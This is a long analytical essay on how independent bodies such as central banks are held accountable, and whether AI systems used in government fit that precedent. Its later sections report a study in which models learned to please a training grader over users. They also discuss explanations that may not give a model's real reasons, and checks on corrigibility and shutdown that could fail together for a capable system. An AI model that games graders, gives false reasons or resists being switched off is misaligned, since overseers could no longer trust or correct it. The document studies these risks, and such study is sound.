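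Other mandates are harder to enforce because they leave the delegate to judge its own success. Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, as amended, requires the bank's Monetary Policy Board to do what "in the Board's opinion" best contributes to stable prices and full employment. A critic can disagree with that opinion but can hardly show that the board has broken the law. Van 't Klooster recalls that Milton Friedman read all the Federal Reserve's annual reports since 1913. Friedman found that officials described monetary policy as powerful and took credit for the results in good years, but in depressions described it as one tool among many, with limited power.

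### What changed when the Fed's transcripts became public

Publication gives outsiders something to check, but it can also change how officials talk to one another. An accident at the Fed let economists measure this effect. Since the 1970s, staff had taped the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept transcripts of the recordings. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same with new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

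Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared what members said in the four years before the discovery and the four years after. They counted words, questions and numbers, and estimated which subjects each member talked about using a statistical model that groups related words. They also separated the two main parts of each meeting. In the first, members present prepared views on the economy. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal for interest rates.

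In the second part, the average member spoke 30 percent more words after the discovery but asked 29 percent fewer questions. Members were reading out speeches more and arguing less. The economy and the Fed's own habits were also changing in those years, so Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. They reasoned that newcomers still have a reputation to make and should react more strongly to publicity. The table shows how newcomers' behavior changed relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed.

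| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Overlap with colleagues' subjects | −7% | +5.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly, since they brought more data and raised subjects that their colleagues had not. In discussing the decision itself, they participated less and conformed more. They also became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan's proposal. When the researchers repeated the test with a false starting date of October 1990, they found almost none of these effects, so newcomers were probably not already changing in this way.

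To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the subjects a member raised predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers gained influence by this measure, including over Greenspan, which suggests that better preparation helped at least as much as conformity hurt. The test is indirect, because colleagues can take up a subject without making a better decision about interest rates.

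Publicity can also push the real argument into private conversations. Laurence Meyer, who joined the Fed's board in 1996, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning. In 2014 Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, advised the Bank of England to publish transcripts of its final decision meetings after eight years but to keep the earlier discussions off the record, and the Bank agreed. With delays this long, transcripts are more useful to historians such as Krippner than to a legislature deciding whether to trust the current officials.

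Simpler disclosures have had faster results. In September 2021, reporters found from financial disclosure forms that the presidents of the Dallas and Boston Feds had traded actively in 2020, while the Fed was rescuing financial markets. Within weeks, both announced that they would leave, though the Boston president cited his health.

### Questions from parliament

Legislators tend to ask about the right things. For *Central banks in parliaments* (2020), Nicolò Fraccaroli, Alessandro Giovannini and Jean-François Jamet analyzed hearings with the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Fed between 1999 and 2019. They found that what legislators talked about depended most on each bank's legal objectives, and that the tone became more negative when inflation was further from the bank's aim.

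Getting an informative answer is harder. The European Parliament's economic committee questions the ECB's president four times a year, but each member usually has only a few minutes for both the question and the reply. A president who gives an incomplete answer can often wait for the next member to speak. The Parliament can't dismiss the president or change the ECB's mandate. Adina Maricut-Akbik studied the Parliament's questions about the ECB's supervision of commercial banks and found that strict confidentiality rules limited what members could challenge. To depend less on the ECB, the committee pays outside economists to write briefing papers before each hearing on monetary policy.

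In *Deliberative Accountability in Parliamentary Committees* (2022), Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey compared British hearings on monetary policy with hearings on taxes and spending. Members of Parliament argued on the merits more with Bank of England officials than with Treasury ministers, because party loyalties interfered in the ministers' hearings. This supports the view that independence can improve debate, although a discussion may also be civil because the members know too little to object.

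In February 2017 Charlotte Hogg, who was about to become a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that she had complied with the Bank's code of conduct. She had in fact failed to declare that her brother held a senior job at Barclays, which the Bank regulates. The committee concluded that she fell short of the standard required for the job, and she resigned the same day, although it had no legal power to remove her. Its members needed no training in monetary policy to see that she should have declared her brother's job.

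### Who gets appointed

Politicians who can't judge each decision can try to choose people whose judgment they trust. Christopher Adolph's *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) suggests that a central banker's career is a useful guide when choosing. Adolph collected data on the careers of central bankers in twenty countries between 1950 and 2000. Van 't Klooster reports that 95 percent were men, 47 percent had spent their whole careers in finance or government, and those from finance preferred higher interest rates.

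Adolph offers two explanations. People who work in finance learn to dislike inflation, and central bankers who hope for a job in finance later have a reason to please future employers. Adolph calls these employers "shadow principals" because they influence central bankers even though no voter or legislature chose them. Governments' choices may also explain part of the pattern, since a government that wants low inflation will look for a banker to appoint. Whatever the cause, legislators can learn something about an appointee's likely votes from their résumé.

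Control over appointments can also undo formal independence. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 West European countries for *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016). People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the regulator had more legal independence. Ministers who could no longer give a regulator instructions apparently compensated by putting allies in charge. Appointments therefore give politicians influence over a body's future decisions, but they are a poor form of accountability in Bovens's sense, because nobody has to explain a past decision.

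### Courts and the duty to give reasons

American law lets judges review the decisions of expert agencies by requiring the agencies to explain them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it, and give reasons for the final version. Courts can strike down a rule they find "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is not an independent agency, canceled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It explained that manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this explanation because, if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at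 least have considered requiring airbags. The justices could see that the agency had ignored an obvious option without knowing how well airbags worked. The government issued a new version of the rule in 1984.

This type of review has become burdensome. Caputo argues that courts increasingly check an agency's procedure as a substitute for checking the substance of its decision, and that agencies protect themselves by writing more. The 1946 law requires a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but the statement for the new limit on fine particles ran to 200 pages. Such material can confuse judges too. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during a 1984 case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

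Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but the people with the most money at stake comment the most. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 1,700 comments on American rules that had attracted little publicity. Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted.

American courts have almost entirely avoided reviewing interest-rate decisions. A federal appeals court wrote in 1929 that such review would be "an unthinkable burden" on a banking system. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, however, challenged the ECB's bond purchases in May 2020. The ECB had bought about €2 trillion of government bonds since 2015 to raise inflation, and the European Union's Court of Justice had approved the program. The German judges held, by seven votes to one, that the ECB had not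 shown that it had weighed the program's benefits against its effects on savers, house prices and government debt. They refused to follow the European court's ruling, which they called "not comprehensible", and ruled that Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB supplied the missing reasoning within three months.

The ECB denied that a national court could give it orders. But its governing council discussed the program's costs and benefits in June, published a summary, and let the Bundesbank pass confidential documents to the German government and parliament. In early July the parliament voted that the ECB had done enough. In 2021 the German court rejected requests to enforce its judgment further. The European Commission began legal action against Germany for defying the European court, but dropped it after the German government promised to respect EU law.

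The purchases never stopped, so the judgment changed the ECB's explanations more than its policy. In 2021 the ECB made weighing side effects an explicit part of its strategy, which partly answers the complaint that central bankers ignore who gains and loses. But the German parliament had to judge the ECB's reasoning largely from documents the ECB had written and selected, some of which the public could not see. Critics accused the court of making an economic judgment of its own, because it dwelt on the harm to savers and said less about people whose jobs the purchases had protected.

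### The power to overrule

Canada gave its government the power to override the central bank after a dispute in which nobody would take responsibility for interest rates. In the late 1950s James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept monetary policy tight while unemployment rose. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, told Parliament that monetary policy was not the government's responsibility. In 1961 the government introduced a bill to remove Coyne. The Senate rejected it, and Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could order a change of policy if it did so openly. Parliament wrote this into law in 1967. No minister has ever issued such an order, but because the power exists, ministers can no longer claim that they have no say over monetary policy.

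Australia came close to giving up a similar power. According to The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure*, the official review of the Reserve Bank recommended in 2023 that the government abolish the power, arguing that monetary policy "must be insulated from short-run political considerations". Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, pointed out that Parliament could still intervene, according to The Canberra Times' *RBA rate calls still face potential parliament veto*. The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* records that the reviewers also told a Senate committee that comparable countries have no such power in their central bank laws. Canada and Britain both do.

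Two former governors of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), Ian Macfarlane and Bernie Fraser, opposed abolishing politicians' power to overrule the bank (Central Banking, *Politicians must be able to overrule RBA, say ex-governors*). Grudnoff (2024) also argued, in a *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission*, that the power served an important function.

The override survived because of party politics. The conservative opposition withdrew its support for the reforms in September 2024 because it feared that the government would fill the new board with allies, so the government needed the Greens' votes. According to InvestorDaily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation*, the Greens first demanded that the treasurer cut interest rates immediately. They dropped that demand but got the government to keep the override. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve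 Bank Reforms) Act 2024* left the override in place and restated the bank's duty to keep the government informed.

The Greens' first demand illustrates why the reviewers distrusted the power. But the treasurer refused, and agreeing would have meant justifying the decision to parliament. The power's effect is hard to measure, because an override of the kind Lohmann described can work without being used.

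### Outside evaluators

After the Bank of England failed to foresee the inflation of 2021 and 2022, its board of directors asked Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. Bernanke reported in April 2024 that the errors had been large, but that other central banks and private forecasters had made similar ones. He also found outdated software and serious flaws in the Bank's main economic model, which staff had been correcting with improvised adjustments. His twelve recommendations included rebuilding the models, studying past errors regularly and publishing alternative scenarios. The Bank promised to act on all of them.

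Few people, and certainly no parliamentary committee, could have examined the model as Bernanke did. But the Bank chose both the reviewer and the subject, and the review did not cover whether the Bank's officials should have raised interest rates sooner. David Stockton, another former Fed official, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2012 and urged it to learn more systematically from its errors. Bernanke had to repeat this advice twelve years later, which suggests that a good evaluation may have little effect if nobody outside the body follows it up. The US Congress has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, but a 1978 law bars the office from examining the Fed's decisions on monetary policy.

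Research on central bank policy may not be a fully independent check, because central bank employees write some of it. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of how central banks' asset purchases, or quantitative easing (QE), had affected output and prices. On average, the studies found that a purchase program raised output by 1.6 percent at its peak. The estimated effect was about 0.7 percentage points higher in papers written entirely by central bank employees than in papers written entirely by academics. All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic ones.

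Central bank economists who reported larger effects from the purchases also had better careers afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation larger was associated with a career improvement of about half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist. In a survey of 24 central banks, 59 percent replied that managers always or often reviewed papers before publication. Researchers at the Bundesbank, whose leaders had criticized the purchases, found smaller effects than academics did, although this evidence is statistically weak. Fabo and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation, that people who believe in economic policy choose to work at central banks. Academics have their own bias, since journals prefer striking results.

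Weale and Wieladek, who had both worked at the Bank of England and had a paper in the sample, disputed the main finding in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023). They showed that a few very large estimates, all from central banks, strongly influenced the comparison. When they used methods that give such outliers less weight, the gap between central bankers and academics shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance. The differences in language and careers remained.

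In a reply also titled *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo and colleagues argued that the outliers should get full weight because good journals had published most of them, and Bernanke and other senior central bankers had cited some in speeches. The reply compared high, middling and low estimates separately and found that central bankers reported larger effects throughout, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain. But officials used the disputed papers in public to defend the purchases, so a legislator who asked for evidence would probably have heard about those papers first.

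Central banks employed 60 percent of the authors in the sample. Van 't Klooster similarly complains that most research on central bank independence comes from central bank researchers who are reluctant to question that independence. This calls for some caution about the studies that link independence with low inflation. It does not discredit them all, since Posen was working at the New York Fed when he published one of the best-known criticisms.

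### What outsiders can check for themselves

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators rarely look for problems in agencies on their own initiative and mainly rely on "fire alarms", rules that let affected people see what an agency is doing and complain. This way, legislators don't need to match the agency's expertise, because the people complaining can bring their own.

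In British network regulation, companies can trigger a review of the regulator's decisions by appealing. When Ofgem set the returns that energy network companies could earn from 2021, the companies appealed to the Competition and Markets Authority, whose panels include economists and hear experts from both sides. The panel accepted Ofgem's estimate of the return that investors needed, but rejected a further cut of a quarter of a percentage point, which Ofgem had made because it expected the companies to beat their targets. The panel could follow the calculations and gave an expert decision a real review. But the process was expensive, and a company with millions of pounds at stake will appeal more readily than a customer with a few.

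Oversight that relies on complaints doesn't work when the people who could complain are content. For years Ofgem let energy suppliers enter the market with few checks on their finances. The suppliers had no reason to complain about lax rules, and their customers enjoyed low prices. When wholesale prices jumped in 2021, more than two dozen suppliers failed. The National Audit Office, which audits public bodies for Parliament, estimated in 2022 that these failures would cost customers £2.7 billion. Its auditors found that Ofgem had failed to check whether suppliers could survive a price shock, but only after the suppliers had collapsed.

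Banks and investors are the best-equipped critics of interest-rate decisions, because they employ economists to study every one. They usually dislike inflation more than other people do, so their scrutiny is one-sided. Someone who loses a job after a rate rise can't tell whether a different decision would have saved that job.

The published votes that Tucker values give legislators a less partial source of expert criticism. In May 2021 Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, voted to buy £50 billion less in bonds than his colleagues wanted because he was more worried about inflation. Members of Parliament without the expertise to build their own forecast could then ask the other eight committee members why they thought he was wrong.

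## Whether AI systems are delegates of the same kind

Members of Parliament could press Haldane's colleagues because each had a reputation and a job to lose, whereas an AI system has neither. Public agencies have nonetheless begun to give AI systems parts of their work, and some writers treat independent expert bodies as the nearest precedent. How well the precedent fits depends on what the systems decide and why governments want them to decide it.

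### From advice to decisions

The United States publishes the fullest inventory of government AI, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects from federal agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses, including a tool that summarizes clinical records, a voice bot for call centers and software that detects unusual network behavior and responds automatically.

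The total is a poor guide to how much AI decides. Only 1,818 of the uses had reached a pilot or full operation, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had retired about 9 percent of them. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because the agency began including research projects. The inventory also omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let other agencies certify that they used common commercial products instead of listing each use, unless the use was high-impact.

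A use counts as high-impact if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for an agency's decision or action. Agencies initially presumed another 110 uses were high-impact but then ruled them out, many because the AI's output didn't meet this test. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thought it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

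Friedler's point matters because the same software can advise in one office and decide in another. An AI system advises when an official studies the case and could easily reach a different answer. It decides with sign-off when its answer stands unless the official objects, and it decides alone when its answer takes effect at once. An official who approves 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, so the signature is a weak check. How often officials reject recommendations, and whether they are right to, would be better evidence of who decides than the software's label.

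Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system a title. Diella began as a government chatbot in January 2025, and Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a cabinet minister that September. Its avatar appeared on a screen in parliament in traditional dress and said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). DW noted that people may write the avatar's script. Rama has said that Diella will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government had not yet fully explained how.

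In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralized purchasing. 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) described Diella as overseeing the process, while Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) described it as helping businesses. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella. None of the three articles describes Diella as having the power to award a contract.

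Central banks use AI mostly for analysis. The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), by a task force of central banks from the Americas, lists uses such as estimating current growth, forecasting inflation, detecting abnormal payments and checking the quality of banknotes. Some banks use language models to extract information from supervisors' documents. In all these cases AI informs a decision or carries out a routine task, and a committee of people still sets the interest rate.

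### Motives for using AI

Majone distinguished delegates who save the principal time from delegates who make the principal's promises believable. Most American government uses of AI are of the first kind. FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, described AI as a way to free employees for questions that need humans. Some uses also tighten control from above. The Administration for Children and Families, for example, uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs. A tool like this helps a president check that officials are following instructions, whereas an independent commissioner can refuse them.

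Central banks want expertise as well as savings from AI, because it can find patterns in data that their older methods miss. Commitment plays little part in decisions to use AI, except perhaps in Albania. Koha quotes Rama as saying that it is hard to be fair in "a country of cousins", which is an argument for having AI decide tenders, since it has no relatives to favour. Albania's economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave more common reasons, including automation and lower costs, in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

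Politicians can also blame AI for unpopular decisions, as they did with a simpler technology in 2020. England had canceled its school-leaving exams, and the independent exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to adjust the grades that teachers proposed, lowering almost 40 percent of them. The government abandoned the results within days, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades. But the education secretary had asked Ofqual to keep grades in line with earlier years, and the formula did so. The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's most senior official was forced out, while the education secretary kept his job.

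### Friedman's computer

Monetary policy is a good test of machine decision-making because economists have imagined machines running it for more than half a century. Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate each year, whatever the state of the economy, and liked to say that a computer could replace the Federal Reserve. The computer would have needed very little intelligence. Friedman wanted it because no president could influence it, and it could not overreact to last month's figures.

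The rule works only if people spend money at a predictable pace. The growth of total spending is roughly the growth of the money supply plus the growth of velocity, which is how often each dollar changes hands. If money grows by 4 percent, spending also grows by 4 percent when velocity is steady, but by only 1 percent when velocity falls by 3 percent, and a recession is then likely. In the 1980s, as banks offered new kinds of accounts, velocity became much harder to predict, and central banks gave up on money-supply targets.

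John Taylor proposed a rule in 1993 that responds to the economy:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. With inflation at 2 percent and no gap, the rule gives a rate of 4 percent. If inflation rises to 4 percent, the rate rises to 7 percent.

A computer can do this arithmetic, but someone must choose the inputs. At the end of 2021, American inflation was 7 percent on the consumer price index and about 5 percent on the Fed's preferred index without food and energy. With no output gap, the rule gives an interest rate of 11.5 percent with the first figure and 8.5 percent with the second. Both are far above the Fed's actual rate, which was near zero, so the rule would have shown that the Fed's rate was too low. The rule would have been less useful in the 1970s, because Athanasios Orphanides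 found that officials then believed output was much further below normal than it was. A computer using their estimates would also have kept interest rates too low.

Congress has considered using such a rule to check the Fed rather than replace it. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2015 would have required the Fed to publish a rule and explain any departure from it. The Senate did not pass the bill.

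Language models can produce something closer to a committee's deliberations. In *FOMC In Silico* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair gave AI agents the roles of Fed policymakers and simulated the meeting of July 2025. Adding political pressure to the scenario increased disagreement among the simulated members. Such simulations may help outsiders predict a committee's decisions, but a model that imitates central bankers also reproduces their weaknesses, including the susceptibility to political pressure that Friedman's computer was supposed to remove.

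### What machines can decide

In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, first published in 2023, the economist Danielsson arranges a central bank's tasks along a continuum. At one end, the objective is clear, the rules are fixed and the same events recur, as in chess. Enforcing detailed rules on commercial banks and running a payment system are close to this end, and Danielsson expects AI to do them better than people. Forecasts and routine advice on interest rates lie in the middle. At the other end are financial crises and sudden inflation, which a central banker may face only once in a career. Danielsson would leave these to people, who may have to work out their objectives as they go.

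Some of the argument is now out of date. Danielsson wrote that AI could not explain itself and that no technology envisaged at the time could reach a group decision from different points of view. Models now write long explanations and work in large teams, though an explanation may not give the real cause of an answer.

The point about objectives has held up better. When Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss authorities wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds, while shareholders received 3 billion. A machine could have predicted how markets would react to each option. Somebody would still have had to specify how to weigh the bondholders' losses against the risk of a wider panic, and nobody had written that down in advance.

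Danielsson also points out that officials can lose their jobs, their reputations or their liberty: "You can hold the AI engine to account, but it will not care." That is true, but people can still be held accountable for what an AI system does. After the grading formula failed in 2020, two senior officials lost their jobs. The difficulty is naming the responsible people beforehand and making sure they have enough control over the system to deserve a penalty if it fails.

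### Who can change the machine?

A machine binds a government only if the government cannot change it. McCallum's objection to contracts with central banks therefore also applies to Friedman's computer, because ministers who can edit the program can break their promise to follow it. The Bank of England similarly set aside its own interest-rate formula in 1973. Like a human governor, the computer needs outside protection, either from a law that is slow to repeal or from control divided among several institutions.

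In one respect, a government can go back on a delegation to software more easily than on one to a central bank governor. Lohmann argued that governments are deterred from firing a governor because everyone sees it, but changing a model's instructions or retraining it on different data might attract no attention. The law would have to make such changes visible, for example by giving a court or parliament a copy of the approved system to compare with the one in use. Outsiders could make that comparison exactly, whereas nobody can check whether a governor has privately given in to political pressure.

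Bitcoin comes close to a monetary rule that no ministry can amend. Its software limits the supply to 21 million coins, and a government that wanted more would have to persuade users around the world to adopt new software. But the limit also prevents any response to a recession, and few employers set wages in bitcoin.

Commitment also conflicts with safety. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, which Danielsson co-wrote before the 2023 article, describes a hypothetical Bank of England system called BoB that performs well for years. The Bank comes to trust it and neglects its backup plans. When BoB then does something unacceptable in a crisis, switching it off could bring down systems that now depend on it. A government commits itself to the system's decisions only if it cannot easily switch the system off, but that also leaves it exposed to the system's errors. Lohmann's proposal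 for central bankers suggests a compromise in which politicians could switch the system off but would have to do so publicly and justify their decision. The Bank would also need staff who could take over the same day.

Diella is weak as a commitment because the state controls it. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built it of rigging tenders in favor of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews. Nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. But a bidder who distrusts those officials has little reason to be reassured that their software has no relatives to favor.

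### An expert who may be misaligned

The best legal case for the precedent is in Caputo (2025), *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, which concerns using AI to help regulate AI. Legislatures have long delegated to agencies that know more than legislators do and may drift from their original purpose, perhaps because an industry has captured them. Researchers call an AI system "misaligned" when its aims differ from those of the people using it. Caputo argues that the two problems are similar enough for the law developed for agencies to help with misaligned AI.

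American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to speak clearly when it delegates a major question. Caputo would limit AI systems in a similar way. A company could have an AI research what level of risk should require a full safety evaluation of a new model, and have an accountable person accept or reject the result. AI could also divide a limited budget for safety testing, with human approval for large shifts. Decisions about autonomous military use of AI might need to stay with people, or with systems under close human instruction. People affected by a rule should be able to comment on it, and the AI should have to respond to their comments.

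The duty to give reasons is the most useful part of the analogy, because it let judges who were not engineers find a serious gap in an agency's reasoning in the airbag case. Agencies must also give the reasons they actually had, and courts will not accept ones their lawyers thought of later. Caputo hopes that AI could meet this duty better than people do, because researchers can monitor a model's written reasoning and study its internal workings, while no court can inspect an official's brain.

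Training can undermine this advantage. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether this teaches models to please the grader. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of a training run without safety training, that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

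If graders reward explanations that look careful, a model may learn to produce them whatever determined its answer. Human agencies do something similar when they write hundreds of pages to satisfy judges, and Adolph found signs that central bankers try to please future employers. But companies that lose from a rule will pay lawyers and engineers to attack an agency's reasons, while a person refused a benefit by an AI system usually can't. The result from Højmark and colleagues comes from a single training run, so it identifies a danger to test for but does not show that systems in government offices behave this way.

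### When checks fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the precedent fails for a sufficiently capable AI system. Rost's reason is that oversight has always relied on "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those who check them. Legislators know less about interest rates than central bankers, but with help from staff economists they can follow an explanation and tell whether inflation is on target.

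Rost tests this claim with six conditions for legitimate delegation. He applies each to an existing institution and then to an imagined superintelligence that has a limited legal mandate, tries to fulfill it, and far exceeds human abilities.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending | Fails, and needs new political theory |
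| Accountability | It explains its decisions and can face consequences | Central banks | Fails now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators with six-month terms | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can contest its power to interfere in their lives | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
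| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU bills | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government still works if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost argues that a weakness in one check on a central bank need not spread to the others. A secretive bank may still have to answer to a committee, and politicians may still replace its governor. Suppose that publication, hearings and appointments each miss one serious fault in five. If they fail independently, all three miss the same fault once in 125 cases. If they fail together because they all depend on an ability that the overseers have lost, all three miss the same fault once in five cases. Rost thinks the checks on a superintelligence would fail together, because publishing its reasons, questioning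 it and deciding whether to replace it all require someone who can judge its work.

Rost's description of central banks is too generous. Legislators get much of their information about a central bank from the bank itself, as in the German parliament's review of bond purchases, so they can make the same mistake both in a hearing and when they consider reappointing a governor. The checks on central banks are therefore already partly connected, and the change he describes is one of degree. His warning is thus more relevant to present AI systems, because checks can start to fail together long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

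Overseers also do not always need to understand how a decision was made. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku. British voters could see that inflation had passed 11 percent without reading the Bank's model. Rost accepts that people can judge an authority by its record, but argues that a superintelligence might influence the measures they use, and that they might not know what would have happened without the superintelligence. The second problem already exists with central banks, since nobody observes the economy under the interest rate the bank rejected.

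Rost acknowledges that having several AI systems check one another might solve some of the problems he finds with a single system. But their errors would have to differ. VoxEU warns that AI systems with similar methods will assess risks in similar ways, so a system built like the one it checks may miss the same fault.

Rost also considers the objection that his result is built into his premises, since he applies tests of public understanding to a machine he defines as beyond understanding. He answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This defends the tests, but the machine's failure on legitimacy still follows largely from the definition. Rost concedes this when he distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could not follow the reasoning even with full access. If AI turns out to be only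 opaque, its failure on legitimacy becomes an engineering problem.

Rost's own example from the courts involves only opacity. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but required warnings about its limits. The program was a simple statistical model, kept secret because the company that sold it claimed it as a trade secret. Its successors in the American inventory raise the same problem more often than the one Rost fears most.

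### A benefit claim and an interest rate

Whether delegating to an AI system meets Tucker's tests for independent bodies depends heavily on the decision. The table compares letting an AI system set an interest rate with letting it decide claims for the disability benefit that Britain introduced in 2013. Regulations for the benefit award points for each difficulty a claimant has. Someone who needs an aid to cook a simple meal gets 2 points, and someone who cannot prepare and cook food at all gets 8. A total of 8 points for daily living earns the standard payment, and 12 earns a higher one.

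| Tucker's test | Disability claim | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Mostly, because the regulations define the points | Partly, because a target leaves open how fast to reach it |
| Settled preferences | On treating like cases alike, but not on how generous to be | On low inflation, but not on how many jobs to risk |
| Commitment problem | Weak | Strong, but solved only if ministers cannot alter the system |
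| Outsiders can judge results | Yes, by rechecking samples and hearing appeals | Slowly, because each decision takes a year or more to work |
| Officials value public esteem | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| No big distributional choices | Passes if the regulations settle them | Disputed |

The benefit decision is better suited to AI but does not call for an independent body. Ministers may properly decide how generous the scheme should be and tell officials to apply it, so they need a system that follows instructions. Its errors could still be serious. Human assessors make different mistakes, some generous and some harsh, but a single system that misreads a rule in 1 percent of a million claims harms 10,000 people in the same way. However, auditors can find the pattern and correct every case at once.

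The case for independence is strongest for setting interest rates, which is also the harder decision to automate. The Bank of England makes about eight rate decisions a year, so a decade would provide only about 80 to study, and their effects would overlap. Testers could run an AI system through thousands of simulated recessions before it started work, which would be impractical with a candidate for governor. But good results would be less reassuring if the system had learned in training what testers reward.

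Governors and machines differ more deeply on the test of esteem, because a machine does not need respect. In Tucker's account, a governor's persistence comes from pride, but a machine's designers have to build it in. They also have to decide when the machine should give way, a decision Tucker would leave to the legislature.

### Rules, courts and contractors

Friedman's fixed rule is a closer precedent than an independent body where the point of using a machine is to remove discretion. But anyone can read Taylor's formula and predict its result, while even a developer may be unable to predict how a language model will treat an unusual case. Governments that want the predictability of a rule can often write one and run it on ordinary software.

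Courts are a better model than central banks for decisions about individuals. A person refused a benefit needs to know the reasons, answer the evidence and have somebody else reconsider the case, and central banks offer none of this. But judges' authority also depends on personal duty and secure tenure, and it would make little sense to protect software from replacement as the law protects a judge. The Wisconsin court kept responsibility with the judge by letting COMPAS inform a sentence but not determine it.

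Most present uses of AI in government resemble private contractors more than central banks or independent regulators. In Britain's disability scheme, private companies employ the health professionals who assess claimants, and an official then makes the decision. An AI system that wrote the assessment would take over the contractor's role. In the American government's inventory of AI uses, 102 ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 on Anthropic's Claude, according to GovExec. The government wrote no mandate for these products, and the companies that sell them hold much of the knowledge of how they work.

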